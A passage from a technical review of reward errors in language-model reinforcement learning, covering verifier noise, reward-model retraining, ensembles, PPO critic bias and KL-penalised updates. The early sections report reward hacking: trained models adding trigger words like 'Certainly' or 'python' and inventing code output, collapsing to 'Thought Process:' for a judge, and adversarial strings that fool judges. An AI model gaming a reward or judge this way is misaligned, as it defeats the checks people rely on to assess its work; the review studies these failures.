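Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on the same task, adding several decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 256 responses per step and new problems throughout. The table gives the percentage of problems each trained model solved on the first attempt.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
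|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common math format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

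Random errors did modest damage, except when the OLMo model was trained with many false negatives. Rejecting a common answer format did almost no damage, because the models learned to write correct answers in another format. This error recurs every time the rejected format appears, but a correct response still earns the highest reward.

Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every response soon received the full reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, since the models mostly added it to ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When the verifier rewarded the word "python", the models wrote code and invented its output, which destroyed their accuracy.

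The error rate before training predicted the outcome poorly. Accepting approximate answers on only one side of the true value gives a lower error rate than accepting them on both sides, yet it led to worse results. Egashira and colleagues found two better predictors: how often the rewarded behaviour occurs at the start of training, and whether it tends to occur with correct answers.

A further test turned part of the persistent error into fresh error by having the verifier accept wrong responses containing the trigger word only some of the time. When it accepted them 80% of the time, the trigger word "python" no longer caused complete collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

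The threshold from Rad and colleagues helps explain this result when applied only to responses with the trigger word. The verifier accepts all the correct ones and a share $p$ of the wrong ones, so $J=1-p$ within this set. At $p=1$, correct and wrong responses earn the same reward. At $p=0.5$, a wrong response earns 0.5 on average and a correct one earns 1. Averaging removes the randomness in single verdicts but leaves an average error of 0.5 on wrong responses, which is too small to change their ranking against correct ones.

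Alternating between the faulty verifier and a perfect one had a similar effect. When the perfect verifier scores every tenth step, a wrong response with the trigger word earns 0.9 on average, still less than a correct one. The runs that had stalled then mostly recovered, but the "python" runs still collapsed unless the perfect verifier scored every second step. A policy that maximised the average reward would not have collapsed, but gradient training can cause collapse anyway, probably because it gives little weight to correct responses once they become rare.

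Persistent errors do less harm if the policy does little to exploit them. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, incomplete unit tests wrongly passed some programs, which inflated the training reward by more than eight points but did not lower accuracy on held-out problems. When the policy does find a weakness, a single token can be enough to exploit it. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues with a language-model judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

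These experiments leave the effects of both KL penalties largely untested. Zhu and Kang set the KL strength to zero in their math runs, and Egashira and colleagues list no KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues penalise distance from the frozen base model. None of these studies compares a moving reference with a frozen one, so they show how random and persistent errors affect training, but not whether averaging through a KL penalty improves the result. The range of models is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used one from the Qwen family.

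### Retrained reward models

Retraining a reward model between rounds makes some of its error independent of earlier versions' errors, and how much depends on whether the new version reuses old labels. Suppose developers train ten versions in turn, each after collecting a new batch of labels, and label noise gives a model trained on one batch an error variance of $\sigma^2$. If each version uses only its own batch, the errors are independent. Under a previous-policy penalty, the policy then depends on the average of the ten versions, which has an error variance of $0.10\,\sigma^2$.

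If each version of the reward model uses all labels collected so far, the last of the ten versions has a variance of $0.10\,\sigma^2$. The average of all ten has a higher variance, $0.17\,\sigma^2$, because it includes the less accurate early versions. Pooling the labels and averaging the reward models are therefore alternative ways to reduce the same noise. Neither reduces a bias that every version shares.

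The policy must also keep what it learned from each version, which is possible if the reference moves with every retraining, as in DeepSeekMath.

Unlike averaging, retraining also lets developers collect new labels on the responses that the current policy exploits. Li, Wu and Liu, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers and then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses caused by false positives recurred. A new search still found strings that fooled the improved judge in 9% to 31% of cases, so the fine-tuning removed only some of the persistent errors.

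A scorer that changes every round can still make persistent errors, especially if it depends on the policy. Some methods train a model without reference answers by rewarding agreement with the majority answer among its own responses. In one such run by He and colleagues, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. Each change in the policy moved the majority answer further towards the policy's own mistakes.

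Updating the scorer may still delay the problem. In experiments that used the model's own confidence as the reward, the policy began to exploit a frozen scorer after about 100 steps but did not exploit an updated one during the full 150 steps. Longer runs by other researchers collapsed even with updated scorers.

### Ensembles

Combining several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. If five models have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.045. But if the models are frozen, the ensemble is also a fixed function, so its remaining error recurs in every round.

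Real judges share many of their errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, this implies a correlation of about 0.44. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. In the example with five reward models, the same correlation would leave an error of 0.074 instead of 0.045.

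A single verifier's errors also tend to occur together. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors across eight responses to the same prompt, although Gupta and Joshi note that differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of it. An error that affects the whole group equally cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The dependence matters more over time if certain kinds of prompt cause it, because the same errors then recur whenever such prompts appear.

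*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* also argues that a majority vote among more verifiers would not address this dependence at all. This claim goes beyond the paper's measurement, which covers only one verifier's errors. A vote could still help if the other verifiers failed on different kinds of prompt, though Kohli's result suggests they would often fail on the same ones.

With a previous-policy penalty, a program could also rotate through the ensemble, using one reward model per round. The policy would accumulate all their scores, so over many rounds the error would approach that of the full ensemble, even though only one model runs at a time. With only a fixed-reference penalty, exact updates would fit the policy to the latest round's reward model alone. None of the studies discussed here tested this rotation or measured how strongly the errors of successive reward models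 correlate.

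## Do critic errors and small-sample noise average out?

A small group of sampled responses gives a noisy estimate of how good each response is, but the noise is new in every round, so it averages out. A critic carries its weights over from round to round, so its errors are correlated across rounds and partly persistent. Their harm depends on how training uses the critic. If the critic only supplies a baseline, even a persistent error adds fresh noise to each policy update.

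### How critic errors reach the policy

GRPO has no critic and gives every token in a response the same advantage. If half the responses get a reward of 1 and half get 0, a useful token in a response that fails later still gets a negative advantage, and a single reward has a standard deviation of 0.5.

PPO uses a critic, and most implementations combine its predictions $V(s_t)$ by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which has a parameter $\omega$ between 0 and 1 (most papers call it $\lambda$). Without discounting and with a single reward $R$ at the end, the advantage of the token chosen in state $s_t$ is

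$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\omega^l\big(V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\big),$$

where $R$ takes the place of the value after the last token.

At $\omega=1$ the sum telescopes to $R-V(s_t)$. An error in $V(s_t)$ then shifts the advantage of every possible next token equally. This shift adds noise, because it changes how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each sampled token, but it leaves the policy gradient unchanged on average over samples.

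When $\omega<1$, the errors no longer cancel. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) points out that the advantage is then biased unless the critic is exact in every visited state. With the common setting $\omega=0.95$, the final reward has a weight of about $5\times10^{-23}$ in the advantage of a token 1,000 tokens before the end. The advantage is in effect the critic's average prediction over the next 20 or so tokens minus its current prediction. If the critic overrates confident-sounding text by 0.1, a token that starts such a passage gets up to 0.1 of undeserved credit in every round, and with a previous-policy penalty this credit would accumulate.

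Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a training failure to such a bias. Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score only complete responses and gives low scores to early prefixes. The critic's predictions therefore rise along the response, which makes the advantages of early tokens too high. The model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. To correct the bias, Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic alone on responses from a fixed policy, and used $\omega=1$ for the critic's training targets while keeping 0.95 for the policy. The score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes.

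Qi and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity in a small test on 1,460 problems that the model could already solve. Training was stable at $\omega=1$ and unstable at 0.99, where the critic predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Restricting the critic's output to that range stabilised training.

### How accurate are critics?

To measure a critic's error, researchers stop a response partway, let the policy finish it many times and compare the average reward with the critic's prediction. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports this measurement for about 5,000 unfinished solutions to 1,000 math problems, with a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model. On problems new to the critic, its mean absolute error was 0.161 at $\omega=1$ and 0.169 at $\omega=0.95$. Predicting the average reward of 40 responses to the prompt instead gave an error of 0.164. The critic's predictions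 were close to that average throughout, so it had learned how hard each problem was but little about how a particular solution was going. Each average from continuations used only 20 samples and so has a standard error of up to 0.11, and this noise accounts for part of all three measured errors.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found the same flatness with 128 to 256 continuations per state. True values often jumped within a response while the critic's predictions hardly moved, in correct and incorrect responses and at several points in training. One cause they propose is that every token in a response has the same training target, the final reward. The squared loss then splits into two parts,

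$$\frac1T\sum_t(V_t-R)^2=(\bar V-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(V_t-\bar V)^2,$$

and the second part penalises any variation within the response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, least squares would still recover the true values, so this penalty explains slow learning better than it explains a permanent bias.

Li and colleagues then trained the critic on only three or four well-separated positions per response. Average accuracy on seven math benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. They used $\omega=1$, so the better critic presumably helped by reducing noise. Training on three randomly placed positions gave 36.6% on the smaller model, slightly worse than training on every token, so using fewer positions is not enough by itself.

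Larger critics may not reduce the error. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained ten critics at each size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the values of one fixed policy. The errors were similar at all sizes but varied sharply with the random seed. Averaging several independently trained critics would reduce the seed-dependent part of the error, but a training run normally keeps one critic from start to finish, so that part can persist.

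Many training reports give only the explained variance, $1-\mathrm{Var}(R-V)/\mathrm{Var}(R)$. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show that at $\omega=1$ a critic reduces the variance of the advantages, compared with a constant baseline, exactly when this number is positive. On the puzzle game Sokoban it stayed low for about the first 150 steps. Reported values differ widely:

- In *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, the explained variance was −39 with a critic learning rate ten times the policy's, and +0.11 with one twenty times as high. At −39, the critic's residuals have 40 times the variance of the rewards.
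- A critic trained on customer-service conversations in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) reached 0.41 on retail tasks and 0.28 on airline tasks.
- Critics for tool use in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reached 0.76 and 0.79.
- In *Le Critique* (2026), critics with access to information hidden from the policy explained more variance in every environment.

Even a perfect critic can have a low value if success is a coin flip until the last few tokens, because it can explain almost nothing before then. A high value can also be misleading. In an unstable run, Qi and colleagues measured values near 1, which were high because the targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions.

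Flat predictions at several stages of training suggest a persistent error. But none of these measurements gives the correlation between a critic's errors in successive rounds, which determines how much averaging would help.

### Larger batches separate noise from bias

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO at many batch sizes. A larger batch reduces fresh noise and leaves bias unchanged, as averaging over rounds does. They approximate the expected cosine similarity between a batch's gradient and the true gradient by

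$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+B_0/B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of responses or episodes, $c$ is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach, and $B_0$ measures the noise.

Both quantities have been measured on simulated control tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, PPO's gradients had a lower $c$ than GRPO's at every checkpoint and less noise at 66 of the 90. When PPO relied heavily on the critic's predictions, $c$ fell further as training went on. GRPO's $B_0$ rose from 144 for five-step episodes to 4,032 for 200-step episodes. At 200 steps, a batch of 1,024 episodes reaches 45% of $c$. Averaging ten such batches would reach 85%, provided the policy barely changed in the meantime.

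The language model results follow the same pattern. On math problems, the best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 responses, while GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant at 1,024 and 4,096. For terminal agents, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the two tied at 2,048, but this comparison has only one training run per setting. Wei and colleagues did not measure gradients in language models, so bias and noise are a plausible but untested explanation for these results.

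### What the error bounds lose

Language model training usually has no discounting, so the maximum response length $T$ roughly takes the horizon's place. The error term in Theorem 1 of Vieillard and colleagues becomes $2T$ times the largest average error. With responses of up to 8,192 tokens and a reward of at most 1, the bound is uninformative unless that error is below 0.00006. The starting term alone takes more than 32,000 rounds to fall below 1, but the training runs described here last hundreds or a few thousand rounds.

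Treating the whole response as one action removes the factor $T$, but the bound then depends on the largest average error over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{4698}$ responses of 1,000 tokens. If their errors were independent and Gaussian, the largest would be about 147 standard deviations. Averaging it down to one standard deviation would take about 21,600 rounds, with a new score for every response in each round. In reality, similar responses have similar errors and the policy never produces most of these responses, but a worst-case norm doesn't reflect either fact. The measurements of critic accuracy don't give this norm either, because they cover only text the policy wrote.

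The theorems also assume a new estimate for every state and action in every round. In a math experiment by Xu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model saw each prompt only about 15 times, with 16 responses each time, so most of the averaging must come from parameters shared across prompts.

For example, suppose that half of all responses check their answer before finishing and half of all responses are correct. The table shows how precisely the data from that run would estimate the effect of checking on the success rate if the policy stayed the same.

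| Data | Responses | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one round | 16 | 0.25 |
| One prompt, whole run | 240 | 0.065 |
| All prompts, one round | 8,192 | 0.011 |
| All prompts, whole run | about 4 million | 0.0005 |

The run has enough data to determine very precisely whether checking helps on average, but not whether it helps on a particular prompt. Sharing one parameter across all prompts therefore reduces the noise, but if checking helps on most prompts and hurts on a few, the shared parameter gets those few wrong in every round.

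### The mean-reward update used for Kimi models

An exact KL-penalised update has the log-ratio $\ln(\pi_{k+1}/\pi_k)=r/\lambda-\ln Z$. Small samples cause a problem because the program must estimate $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]$ from the sampled responses.

At $\lambda=0.05$, a response with reward 1 contributes $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, to the average $Z$, while a response with reward 0 contributes 1, so an estimate of $Z$ from 16 responses depends almost entirely on how many of them are correct.

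The Kimi update uses the mean reward $\bar r$ in place of $\lambda\ln Z$, so its target for the log-ratio is $\Delta/\lambda$, with $\Delta=r-\bar r$. An identity proved by Zhang shows what this leaves out:

$$\lambda\ln Z=\bar r+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1}),$$

with $\pi_{k+1}$ the exact update. The missing term is never negative, so the targets are too high, and a policy that met all of them would have probabilities adding up to more than 1.

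Xu and colleagues work out which policy fits these targets best. Let $u(y)$ be its log-ratio. Minimising the average of $\frac12(\lambda u-\Delta)^2$ under $\pi_k$, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

$$u(y)=\frac{\Delta(y)}{\lambda}-\frac{\nu}{\lambda^2}\,e^{u(y)},$$

where the constant $\nu\ge0$ enforces the constraint. In closed form,

$$\pi_{k+1}(y)=\pi_k(y)\exp\Big(\frac{\Delta(y)}{\lambda}-W\Big(\frac{\nu}{\lambda^2}e^{\Delta(y)/\lambda}\Big)\Big),$$

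where $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $we^w$. The same policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)-\frac{\nu}{2\lambda}\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_k),\qquad \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_k)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_k}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

Using the mean reward therefore adds a second penalty, which grows with the square of the probability ratio and so restrains large increases most.

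For rewards of 0 and 1, the strength of this penalty depends on the current success rate $p$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the factor in front of $\chi^2$ approaches $p(1-p)/2$, so the penalty remains even when the KL penalty vanishes. In that limit, the penalty for moving all probability to correct responses is $(1-p)^2/2$, which is 0.45 at a success rate of 5% and 0.02 at 80%. The probability of each wrong response is multiplied by about $e^{-p/\lambda}$, compared with $e^{-1/\lambda}/p$ under the exact update. The table gives the success rate after one fully solved round at $\lambda=0.05$.

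| Success rate before | After the exact KL update | After the mean-reward update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.99998% | 38% |
| 10% | 99.999998% | 90% |
| 50% | above 99.9999% | 99.998% |

The mean-reward update is also less sensitive to which responses are in the group. Suppose the success rate is 1% and each method computes a wrong response's baseline from the other 15 responses in its group of 16. In 86% of groups, none of those 15 is correct, and both methods set the wrong response's target log-ratio to 0. If one is correct, the target is −17.3 under the exact formula but only −1.3 under the mean-reward update. A lone correct response gets a target of +20 under both methods, so the mean-reward update mainly helps by not suppressing wrong responses too strongly.

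The extra penalty makes the averaging over rounds less exact. The log-ratio $u$ is now a concave function of the reward, so overrating a response raises its log-probability less than underrating it by the same amount lowers it. Fresh noise therefore cancels only partly, and responses with noisier scores lose probability on average. A round's weight also depends on the success rate. At $\lambda=0.05$, a round adds 4.1 to the log-odds of a correct response over a wrong one when the success rate is 1%, and 10.7 when it is 50%. The exact update would add 20 in both cases.

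Xu and colleagues tested the method on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, with 512 prompts per round. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 495 rounds and the 30-billion-parameter model for 300. GRPO and the mean-reward update both took 16 gradient steps on each batch. "Fresh data" in the table means a policy-gradient method that sampled new responses for every step. Rewards were −1 and +1, so a given $\lambda$ is effectively half as strong as with rewards of 0 and 1. Scores are percentages, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

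| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | 17.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| 7B | Fresh data | 18.7 | 18.3 | 18.5 |
| 7B | Mean reward, $\lambda=0.005$ | 19.7 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| 7B | Mean reward, $\lambda=0.01$ | 17.6 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| 7B | Mean reward, $\lambda=0.02$ | 22.5 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| 30B | GRPO | 36.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| 30B | Mean reward, $\lambda=0.01$ | 50.0 | 35.1 | 42.6 |
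| 30B | Mean reward, $\lambda=0.1$ | 50.8 | 37.2 | 44.0 |

Fitting the exact formula with an estimated $Z$ was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger $\lambda$, as the analysis predicts. Sampling fresh data for every step took about 4.5 times as long per token as the mean-reward update.

The gains over GRPO are weak evidence for error averaging. On the smaller model, fresh data gave nearly the same score as the mean-reward update, so most of the gain probably comes from handling data from an older policy better. On the larger model, GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of whole responses, also averaged 44.0, even though it has no penalty that accumulates rewards.

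### KL-regularised Q-learning

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, train a language model as a token-level value function. They write the value of choosing token $a$ after text $s$ as

$$q(s,a)=\tau\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}+V(s),$$

where $\mu$ is the frozen model from supervised fine-tuning and $V$ is an extra output of the network. The program fits $q$ by least squares to returns that mix observed rewards with the network's own predictions. The policy is part of $q$, so it improves through this fit and needs no objective of its own. Any error in the fitted difference between two tokens also enters the policy directly, divided by $\tau$.

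The penalty is measured against the frozen model, so by itself it averages nothing across rounds. But the method also has a setting $\alpha$ that moves each target a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the old value to the new return. Brown and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to adding a penalty of strength $\lambda=\tau(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for moving away from the previous policy, which makes the averaging weight $\beta=1-\alpha$. They set $\alpha=1$ in all experiments, so $\beta$ was zero.

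Experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model compared the method with PPO on summarising Reddit posts and responding in dialogue. Both methods reached similar rewards at similar distances from the frozen model. GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred the new method's responses at every penalty strength tested, but it judged responses to only 32 prompts per task, and the confidence intervals are wide.
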